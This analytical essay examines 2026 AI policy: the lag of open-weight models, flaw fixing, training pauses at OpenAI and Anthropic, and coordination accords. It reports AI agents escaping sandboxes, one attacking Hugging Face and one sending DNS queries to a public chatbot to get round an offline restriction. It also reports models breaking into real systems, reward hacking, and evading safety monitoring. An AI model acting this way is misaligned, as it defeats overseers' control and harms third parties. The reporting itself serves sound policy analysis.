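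Even for general ability, the measured lag depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may make a model look more capable than it is. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average general lag at four months, within the range for public tests.

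The 143 days between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3's planned release measure Anthropic's head start more directly than the other figures, though none is exact. This measure works only if GLM-5.3 is a good enough substitute for Mythos. It probably is for finding flaws, but its lower scores for writing exploits suggest that the most demanding attackers would still have preferred Mythos.

### What defenders can do within the lag

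Withholding denies attackers a capability only until someone else releases it. Its value therefore depends on how much defenders get done in the meantime.

Suppose defenders need four months to fix 100 serious flaws, at 25 a month. If an open-weight model arrives after three months, 25 flaws remain, and attackers have one month to use them. If it arrives after six months, defenders will have finished two months earlier.

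The three-month lag is too short to close every flaw, but it still helps a great deal. One *flaw-month* is one flaw staying open for one month while attackers have the model. If the developer releases its model immediately, the number of open flaws falls from 100 to zero over four months, averaging 50, for a total of 200 flaw-months. With a three-month lag, only 25 flaws are still open when attackers get the model, and these close over the next month, for a total of 12.5 flaw-months.

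| | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders start at once | 25 flaws open; 12.5 flaw-months | None open |
| Defenders start two months late | 75 flaws open; 112.5 flaw-months | None open |

When the lag is short, defenders who start late lose most of it. The example also assumes that defenders know about every flaw at the start and that users install each fix immediately, so real defenders would need more time.

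Fixing flaws has been far slower than finding them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that its models had found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months, but people had reviewed only about 6,000. By early November the total was 37,966, with 217 marked as fixed, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by the security company VulnCheck. VulnCheck also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it.

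Dividing 217 by 37,966 would understate the progress, because most of those findings were still unreviewed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a narrower count of 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects at the end of November. Anthropic had confirmed fixes for 629 of them, or 12%. Both counts also leave out much of the work because, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without reporting them to Anthropic's public list. Large companies may have used the head start well, while the volunteers who maintain much open-source software could not keep up.

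A published security fix can help attackers if it reaches users late. In an experiment summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 took Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users and turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Users therefore remain at risk until they install the update, which may be weeks after a programmer writes it.

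Defenders might have found many of these flaws with older models if they had spent as much. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws made public in May was 262% above the 2025 average, but Epoch AI notes that spending on the search had also risen sharply. When curl's maintainers first tried Mythos Preview, after using several other AI tools, it found one minor flaw. If older models were nearly as good at finding flaws, withholding Mythos mainly denied attackers its ability to exploit them.

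### Would an earlier release have done much harm?

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his argument that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. He had expected more attacks but no sudden change in risk, and he saw little public sign of such a change more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. By 30 October, after a wave of critical flaws and reported hacks, he still largely held his view but was nervous about it.

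The small number of attacks after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence for his argument. By then, some of the world's largest software companies had been using Mythos to fix flaws for almost five months, so either the danger had been exaggerated or this head start had worked. The later wave of critical flaws is equally hard to interpret, because defenders would also disclose more flaws if they were searching harder.

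In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that the restriction had already lost its purpose because open-weight models had closed the gap. That was premature, since AISI judged that month's best open-weight model to be level with closed models from before Mythos Preview. His argument became much stronger once people could download GLM-5.3.

### An open-weight model with less hacking skill

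Moonshot tried to limit misuse without restricting access by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This reduced the model's hacking skill, but it was still much better at hacking than its predecessor.

Much of the hacking skill probably came from other parts of the training. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning, which a developer cannot remove without making the model much less useful. People who download Kimi can also train it further on the removed material. That takes more work than disabling refusals, so removing the material may still stop less skilled attackers.

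GLM-5.3 was already available when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, so an attacker who found Kimi inadequate could use GLM-5.3 instead. Moonshot's removal of training data would have denied attackers more if Z.ai had done the same. Still, Anthropic's competitors did show restraint through OpenAI's registration rule, Z.ai's two-week delay and Moonshot's removal of training data. Anthropic's example may have encouraged them, although all three companies had their own reasons to avoid blame for an attack.

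### Did users move to less restricted models?

Some people surely wanted the cyber capabilities Anthropic withheld, but public usage figures do not show how many turned to GLM-5.3 for them. OpenRouter's counts do not record whether another model had refused a customer's request, and they exclude use on private hardware, which attackers have good reason to choose.

The popularity of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, is a poor guide to whether users were seeking hacking ability. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Flash attracted many OpenRouter users under the name Ox Alpha before Z.ai confirmed what it was. Those users could not have chosen it for GLM-5.3's reputation in hacking, though some may have noticed that it refused requests less often.

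Some customers may have switched only because they wanted a cheaper model. AISI compared costs on security tasks that GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 both always solved. At the developers' advertised prices, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. A security company could therefore save more than half its costs on such tasks by switching, even if Claude had never refused its requests. Legitimate users whom Claude refused could apply for Anthropic's vetted access, which probably kept some from leaving.

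OpenRouter could separate these motives by comparing how much two groups used GLM-5.3 after its release: customers whose security requests a closed model had refused, and customers who did similar work without refusals.

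## Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic withheld Mythos after training was finished. Later in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed training itself. Customers keep access to existing models when a training pause begins, so any loss of users has to come later.

Developers train large models in stages. The first, *pretraining*, teaches a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In a later stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.

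### What stopped and what continued

In July, thousands of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a *sandbox*, a closed environment for testing models, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to shut it down, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

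OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the post. OpenAI had also concluded on 7 August that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy, which gave it a second reason for caution.

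Smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI said in its newsletter that it had not paused all research, training or customer products. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August, with the largest run on hold, OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though this count does not measure the size of the experiments.

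On 20 September another OpenAI agent got out of its sandbox. It was supposed to identify the author of an article without using the live internet, but it found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (罗, 2026), a commentary for the Beijing News, describes how the agent first tested the connection by asking for the capital of France. OpenAI's monitoring caught the behaviour within 15 minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as planned, and staff took two and a half hours to shut it down by hand.

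OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models, and any other runs of them that used tools. It said it would resume after confirming that it had closed a gap in its system and attacking the system to look for others. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, says that ChatGPT and the public API kept working normally, and that OpenAI would not restart the interrupted run but would begin a new one with more measures to keep the model behaving as intended.

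Anthropic also paused some training over the summer, after its own models broke into real computer systems during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company paused the higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by that date, but some tasks were still waiting for human review.

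Anthropic had no such trigger when it postponed pretraining from November to January, a delay Amodei disclosed on 30 November. He wrote that the company wanted to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment, Rojas reported. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

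| Slowdown | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run for longer | Smaller runs, other research, products | Hugging Face attack; Astra's possible hacking ability |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks, for several weeks | Other training, products | Break-ins during tests |
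| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | ChatGPT and the API | Second sandbox escape |
| Anthropic, November–January | The start of pretraining for the next model | Current models stay on sale | Better security and alignment |

### How a delay in training could cost users

A training pause moves users to other providers only if it delays a release, a rival offers a better model in the meantime, and customers care enough about the difference to switch.

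Suppose companies A and B each plan to release a model every ten weeks, five weeks apart, and each model is better than the one scheduled before it. A's next model is due in week 10 and B's in week 15, so A would have the best model for five weeks. If A releases its model two weeks late, it leads for three weeks. If A releases it six weeks late, in week 16, B's better model is already out and A does not lead at all.

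If A releases the model after the delayed one on time, in week 20, it retakes the lead after losing only five weeks at the top. If every later model is also six weeks late, each one will come out a week after a better model from B, and A will never lead again. This invented example assumes that the delay does not make A's model any better. In practice, A could use the wait to improve its methods, which would recover some of the loss.

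A delay in reinforcement learning can affect customers quickly because the model may be close to release, while a delay in pretraining takes longer to affect them because reinforcement learning and testing still have to follow. Meanwhile, Anthropic can keep improving and releasing models it has already pretrained. Customers may therefore not notice the January start until well into 2027, if at all.

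Moving staff can affect customers sooner than pausing training. In spring 2026 Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused work on most new features. Customers waiting for a paused feature had a reason to look elsewhere, even though Anthropic had not withdrawn a model.

### What the release dates show

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, 45 days after it discovered the Hugging Face attack. The attack could therefore have delayed Astra by at most 45 days, and probably by less, because OpenAI would have needed some of that time anyway to finish and test the model. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that the company was slowing the release, so there was probably some delay.

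The time between releases might reveal a longer delay.

| Releases | Days between them | Training pause in that period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (26 June, to selected partners) to GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | 69 | OpenAI's first |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra (by 17 November) | At most 75 | OpenAI's second |
| Fable 5 (9 June) to Fable 5.1 (1 September) | 84 | Anthropic's summer pause |
| Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 (9 November) | 69 | None of the main pauses |

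Anthropic took 15 days longer to produce the release that followed its summer pause than the next one. Pausing part of the training for several weeks might cause about that much delay. But the government also forced Fable 5 off the market for 19 days during that period, and the two updates may have needed different amounts of work. OpenAI paused during both of its release intervals, so neither can serve as a comparison.

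The rankings also don't show clearly whether pausing set OpenAI back. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took first place on Epoch AI's general index of model capabilities when it was released on 9 November. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Two pauses in the preceding four months had not left OpenAI visibly behind, though it might have been ahead without them. The index ranks models only once outsiders can test them, so it may not reflect a large difference between the companies' unfinished models.

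There is little sign that Anthropic slowed its releases because OpenAI had paused. Fable 5.1 came out the day after Anthropic described its own pause, and two days before Astra. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. Possible explanations include competitive pressure and Mythos 5's misbehavior during one of the institute's tests that summer.

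These dates also don't show that any rival sped up. Z.ai and Moonshot released strong open-weight models between August and November, but both had been releasing new models before OpenAI paused. To show that a rival responded, a researcher would need to know when it had planned to start its training runs and whether it moved those dates after hearing about the pause.

OpenAI did not obviously lose users after its first pause either. A week after Astra's launch, OpenAI closed its $200 plan to new subscribers because demand was so high. Without a measurable loss, D cannot be calculated. Some customers may have left for a rival in August while new ones arrived in September, and this would not be visible in OpenAI's total.

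Anthropic's current delay is a better test because researchers can prepare for it. They could use the intervals between earlier Claude releases to estimate when the next model would have come out, then track customers who already use both Anthropic and a rival. If those customers shift work to the rival after that date and before the delayed model appears, the delay is a plausible cause. The researchers would still have to separate the delay's effect from that of a particularly good rival model, which would have attracted customers anyway.

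### Safety pauses and ordinary delays

Companies also delay models because of poor performance, broken software or a shortage of computing power. OpenAI closed its $200 plan because it was short of computing power, which delayed access for the customers it turned away. The closure came between the two training pauses, and a reader could easily mistake all three for a single safety measure.

Some of Anthropic's earlier slowdowns are harder to classify. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model had begun *reward hacking*, or getting a high score without doing the task properly. In April it stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. It had been producing tasks faster than it could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it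 is doing. During the freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, from reward hacking to tasks that did not work.

Repairing those tasks makes a model safer and also a better product, because programmers do not want a model that passes tests by cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating, and in simulations that model attacked other computer systems and tried to get around safety monitoring. Since the same fault can produce bad code in one setting and attacks on computer systems in another, a company may have both commercial and safety reasons for stopping to fix it.

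The November delay could also have an ordinary explanation. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on the later stages anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. Anthropic could settle the question by showing its evaluators the original schedule and what its computers did during the six weeks. If the computers ran other training at full capacity, the delay was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds.

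### What the slowdowns cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US developers are so close together. If Anthropic is three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half its lead. If it is 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers, six weeks is 12% to 23% of that lead. In November, OpenAI matched Anthropic's new model on Epoch AI's index in only about eight days, so a company that delays a release by six weeks could easily lose first place.

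Lifland's estimate that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two to three days is consistent with this, because Lifland was measuring the benefit to the world and Amodei the setback to Anthropic. Together, their figures imply that Anthropic gives up 14 to 21 days of its own schedule for each day the world gains. That is a poor trade unless Anthropic uses the time to make its own model much safer or persuades others by its example to slow down too.

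*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had paused in September "at a real competitive cost". The claim is plausible, since OpenAI abandoned a training run, but Constantin gives no figure for the cost. OpenAI also had a reason to emphasise the cost, because it was using the claim to argue for shared rules that would stop cautious developers from falling behind.

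In its August post, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. With a fixed number of computers, the company can then do 100 units of monitored work where it could previously do 120. Losing a sixth of its capacity is equivalent to stopping that work for two weeks in every twelve. Over a year, permanent safeguards could therefore reduce the amount of work OpenAI does by more than the pause that introduced them, unless it buys more computers or makes the monitoring use less computing power.

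### Too short, or self-serving?

Some critics welcome the pauses but think they achieve little. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the changes "a good first step". In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), he said that the field needs slowdowns that are predictable and that outsiders can verify, and that companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent such incidents. OpenAI's second sandbox escape, about a month after it announced better security, supports his point about controls. Either the first pause had not given the company enough time to find every gap, or the company had not looked in the right places.

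Others see commercial motives. Semafor argues that "Safety is the product" because OpenAI will not last long if it sells unreliable systems. If so, OpenAI would have had good reason to pause even if no rival or regulator had been watching. A commercial motive explains the pauses after the two escapes better than it explains Anthropic's November delay, which followed no incident.

Luo, the Beijing News commentator, accepts that the incidents and the danger were real, but points out that the companies calling for a slowdown are the ones in the lead. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai similarly describes Anthropic as building a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. A slowdown helps protect a company's lead only if its rivals slow down too, because otherwise they have more chance to catch up. The suspicion of self-interest therefore applies more to the companies' proposals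 for common rules than to the pauses they have already made.

A pause could still benefit a company by improving its reputation. Nolan describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look the most concerned about safety without slowing so much that customers leave. Both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share offering and began trading on 19 November. It announced the delay 11 days later, so the announcement cannot have helped to sell those shares. Luo reports that Altman put off OpenAI's share offering for the year because the company still had a lot of safety work to do, which is an expensive step if the company only wanted good publicity.

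Federal pressure does not explain the pauses well. In the week of OpenAI's second pause, President Trump said the US would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). But lawmakers were pressing the companies to slow down, and OpenAI had just had to warn several federal agencies about what its agents had done on their websites.

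### Does a lone pause set an example?

In a July letter, more than 1,100 employees of leading developers asked the US government to help create a way to slow AI development. According to Axios, the signatories acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Yet within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training without an agreement to do so.

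In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their models had broken into real systems. On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. OpenAI disclosed its pause on 18 August, and Anthropic disclosed one of its own on 31 August. The July break-ins gave each company enough reason to pause, though the timing might suggest that Anthropic copied OpenAI. Some people in the industry credited the employees' letter instead.

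There is better evidence that OpenAI's disclosures influenced Anthropic. Anthropic says that OpenAI's report of the Hugging Face attack prompted the investigation in which it found its own break-ins. Anthropic also built its simulations using details that OpenAI had published. OpenAI's disclosure, more than its pause, led Anthropic to look for a problem and then act on it.

Amodei thinks such influence normally works through hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company but also works to some extent for others. If he is right, Anthropic could lose first place by delaying and still keep some of its influence.

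Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that leads in order to set an example also gives its rivals a reason to race. They may copy both its safety practices and its speed. He considers Anthropic's standard of safety badly inadequate, so he thinks spreading it is not worth the added racing. A pause avoids part of this problem because it demonstrates restraint, but only if the company does not rush afterwards to make up the time.

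How good the example has to be depends on what a developer believes about its rivals. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggests supposing that rapid development has an 80% chance of going well in Anthropic's hands and a 60% chance in anyone else's. He concludes that stopping alone would be a bad bet. A shorter pause is a different matter. If Anthropic has a 50% chance of getting to the most powerful systems first, the overall chance of a good outcome is:

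0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70

If a pause cuts Anthropic's chance of being first to 40% and nothing else changes, the chance of a good outcome falls to 68%. Anthropic can offset this loss by using the pause to raise the chance of a good outcome if it is first from 80% to 85%. Its example can also offset the loss if it raises the chance of a good outcome when a rival is first from 60% to just over 63%. This fairly small improvement is enough because rivals are now more likely to be first.

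These probabilities are guesses, and someone who trusts Anthropic no more than its rivals would see no loss when it falls behind. But the probabilities show why people who agree about the danger can disagree about pausing alone. People who think rivals ignore each other's conduct will want the pause to produce larger safety gains inside Anthropic than people who think rivals respond.

Anthropic's latest delay is a better test than the summer pauses of whether rivals imitate a developer that stops, because no shared incident gives them the same reason to stop. The delay became public only on 30 November, so it is too early to see a response in rivals' training schedules.

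## Attempts to coordinate: policy clauses, accords and proposed laws

When Amodei disclosed Anthropic's November delay, he also proposed a law that would slow every leading developer. For several years, companies had been looking for ways to restrain themselves together, first through clauses in their own safety policies and then, in autumn 2026, through public accords.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

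An *adjustment clause* lets a developer relax a safeguard if a rival goes ahead without one. OpenAI added such a clause to the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. OpenAI's announcement of the change said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

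The clause rests on the assumption that people who want help with an attack can get it from a rival. If all of them can, D for that dangerous use is close to 1 and OpenAI's refusal prevents little harm. But some may not know about the rival's model, or may find it too weak or too expensive, and relaxing OpenAI's safeguard would give them help they would otherwise lack.

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The third version of the policy, published in February 2026, dropped that promise and separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Time magazine reported that the company still promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it both led the field and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

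A promise to delay that binds only the leading developer is weak when the race is close. OpenAI tied Anthropic's best model within about eight days in November, so the two companies could easily disagree about who was ahead. If both had this policy and each believed the other was leading, neither would have to delay.

### Why conditional promises need checking

A simple game shows what such promises can achieve. Developers A and B each choose whether to pause or continue. The payoffs are invented. A's payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

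| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. A does better by continuing either way, and so does B. Both continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The promise "I pause if you pause" can solve the problem if each developer sees what the other is doing and responds at once. Continuing then makes the other continue too, so the real choice is between 3 each and 1 each. But training takes place in private data centres, and B could announce a pause while secretly carrying on. Suppose that A detects this with probability *p* and resumes its own training, leaving B with 1. B's expected payoff from cheating is:

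4(1 − p) + 1p = 4 − 3p

The expected payoff from cheating is less than 3, the payoff from honesty, only if *p*, the chance of detection, is above 1/3. If a developer caught cheating also pays a penalty of 2, the expected payoff falls to 4 − 5*p*, and a chance of detection above 1/5 is enough. A larger penalty can make up for weaker inspection, but no penalty deters cheating if the chance of detection is zero.

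A promise of the form "I relax if you do" is also vulnerable to mistakes. If one developer wrongly concludes that the other has relaxed, it relaxes its own safeguards, the other sees a real relaxation and follows, and nothing in the promise restores the safeguards afterwards. Suppose two developers start with strict safeguards and each has a 5% chance per quarter of making this mistake. The chance that both are still strict after two years, or 16 opportunities for error, is 0.95¹⁶, about 44%. With five developers watching one another, the chance that all are still strict is about 13%.

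OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent developers from repeatedly loosening their safeguards in response to one another. If developer A may relax its safeguards only to a level still stricter than developer B's, B has no grounds to relax in response, and the loosening stops there. This works only if both measure strictness the same way, and developers have no agreed scale. If each overrates its own safeguards, each can sincerely claim to be stricter than the other while both become laxer.

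### A scheme for pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed tying a pause to test results, so that developers would not have to guess at each other's intentions. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
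3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and the developers put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the developers meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they sign an agreement that sets out when to pause. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, who tests their models and tells them when to pause. In the last, the law requires the tests and the pauses.

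The shared auditor most directly addresses secret cheating, because one organisation can inspect every participating company. But every version depends on tests that catch the danger in time, and the voluntary version also relies on a company to report its own failure, knowing that the report will reveal to rivals what a model can now do. Alaga and Schuett also recognised that an agreement among competitors to stop work could break antitrust law.

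Something like the third step happened without any agreement in summer 2026, when OpenAI's report of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to look for similar break-ins. Anthropic paused some training but decided for itself what to pause and when to resume.

### From Amodei's plan to the White House accord

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps towards *pacing*, which he defined as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models while training continues. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

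The first step, letting evaluators work inside AI companies, addresses the verification problem because evaluators who can watch training should be more likely to notice a secret run than outsiders who test only the finished model. Anthropic committed to this step at once, offering evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. OpenAI promised to match the commitment within a day, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right" but made no comparable promise in that post.

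When asked on 11 September why he didn't sit down with Amodei, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis to make a plan, Sam Altman answered, "I think that will happen." Oreskovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* that Altman had also told staff OpenAI might coordinate a pause with other developers, though he did not know whether they would all agree. Nobody explained whether a joint pause would stop work completely or only slow it, or who would monitor it.

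A few days later Altman said that OpenAI would start without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption. He argued that older safety policies dealt mainly with releasing finished models and neglected what happens during development. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that OpenAI now writes a *safety case*, a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough, before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly. Altman also favoured shared industry standards for monitoring and misalignment. Writing a safety case makes a company consider safety before it trains a model, but if the company judges its own case, rivals have little reason to rely on it.

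President Trump and six companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, but it did not slow any developer down. The accord calls for developers to adopt four layers of control: internal monitoring during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

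Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei signed but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The regular meetings may prove the most useful part, because developers could use them to agree on common tests, which would be a step towards the common triggers that made American trading halts work.

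On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Shared warnings could still speed up investigations like the one OpenAI's disclosure prompted at Anthropic.

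The table compares these efforts with two others, the government's framework for testing models before release and the law Amodei proposed on 30 November.

| Effort | Who has joined or backed it | Trigger | Verification | Penalty | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's three steps, September | Anthropic; OpenAI matched the first step | None set for slowing down | Embedded evaluators | None yet | China, until the third step |
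| Altman's joint pause, September | No announced members | None given | None given | None given | Unclear who would join |
| White House accord, 29 September | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | None; the controls apply continuously | Internal checks, outside auditor, board committee | None | Microsoft; Chinese developers |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries, including France and Canada; ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | A serious incident, for warnings | Outside testing "where appropriate" | None | The US, China, Google, Meta |
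| US pre-release framework, from June | Voluntary for developers | A planned release of a top model | Government access before release | None in the order itself | Foreign developers; models kept for internal use |
| Amodei's principles for a law, 30 November | A proposal from Anthropic | A new model with significantly greater capabilities | Licensed testers, embedded evaluators | Government could block training or release | Developers outside US jurisdiction |

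None of the agreements that companies have actually signed contains a condition under which they must all stop.

### Government access before release

The June 2026 executive order behind the pre-release framework called for the government to have access to leading models for up to 30 days before their release. The order stated that it was not intended to require a licence. But the government had stronger tools, and it used export controls against Fable and Mythos and had OpenAI restrict the first release of GPT-5.6. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

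A government that controls releases can hold back close substitutes at the same time, as it did with Fable and GPT-5.6 in June, which gives it one clear advantage over a company acting alone in preventing displacement. But that overlap was a side effect of two separate decisions, and the government published no common trigger that developers could plan around. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

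A thirty-day testing period before release also does not cover earlier stages. A developer could finish a powerful model, keep it off the market and use it to build the next one without starting the testing period.

### Amodei's principles for a law

In his November essay, Amodei tries to close that gap by proposing five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had already reported in June that he supported giving the government power to stop dangerous models.

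Lifland quotes most of the details. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new leading model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models. The government could block any release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, following a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

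The speed limit is the most concrete proposal. AI already writes much of the code that developers use to build its successors, and Amodei fears *full recursive self-improvement*, in which models build better models without human involvement or understanding. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could extend the waiting period. Anthropic has begun a 14-day version as an experiment.

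Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects of these waiting periods, giving medians with wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longer period generously assumes that the period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
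|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The first milestone moves by roughly one waiting period and the second by somewhat less than two. On these estimates, even the 14-day version gains far more time than Anthropic's postponement of pretraining, which gains two to three days if the company keeps it up.

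A waiting period is also easier to define in law than "adequate" safety, since it has a start and an end. Enforcing it would be harder, because inspectors would have to establish which model an engineer or another AI agent had used for a piece of research, and the companies would have to agree on when a model counts as significantly more capable. A developer could avoid the waiting period by releasing many small upgrades that are each below that threshold.

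To pace AI development, Amodei would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland's group prefers to cap the computing power companies can use for AI research. Inspectors may find it easier to measure computing power than to judge whether a safety argument is good enough, but a cap would also hold back harmless research.

Any law will have to pass a new Congress. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that Democrats take control of both houses in January, and that Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have disagreed about China and open-source AI all year.

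### Why antitrust law gets in the way

A company that considers pausing alone worries that its customers will go to a rival. Antitrust law protects exactly that movement, because the threat of losing customers makes companies improve their products. The legal difficulty with a joint pause follows in four steps:

1. If one developer delays a model, customers can go to another developer. If all the leading developers agree to delay, customers have nowhere better to go, and may pay the same price for a weaker product.
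2. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without a detailed inquiry into their effects.
3. They judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.
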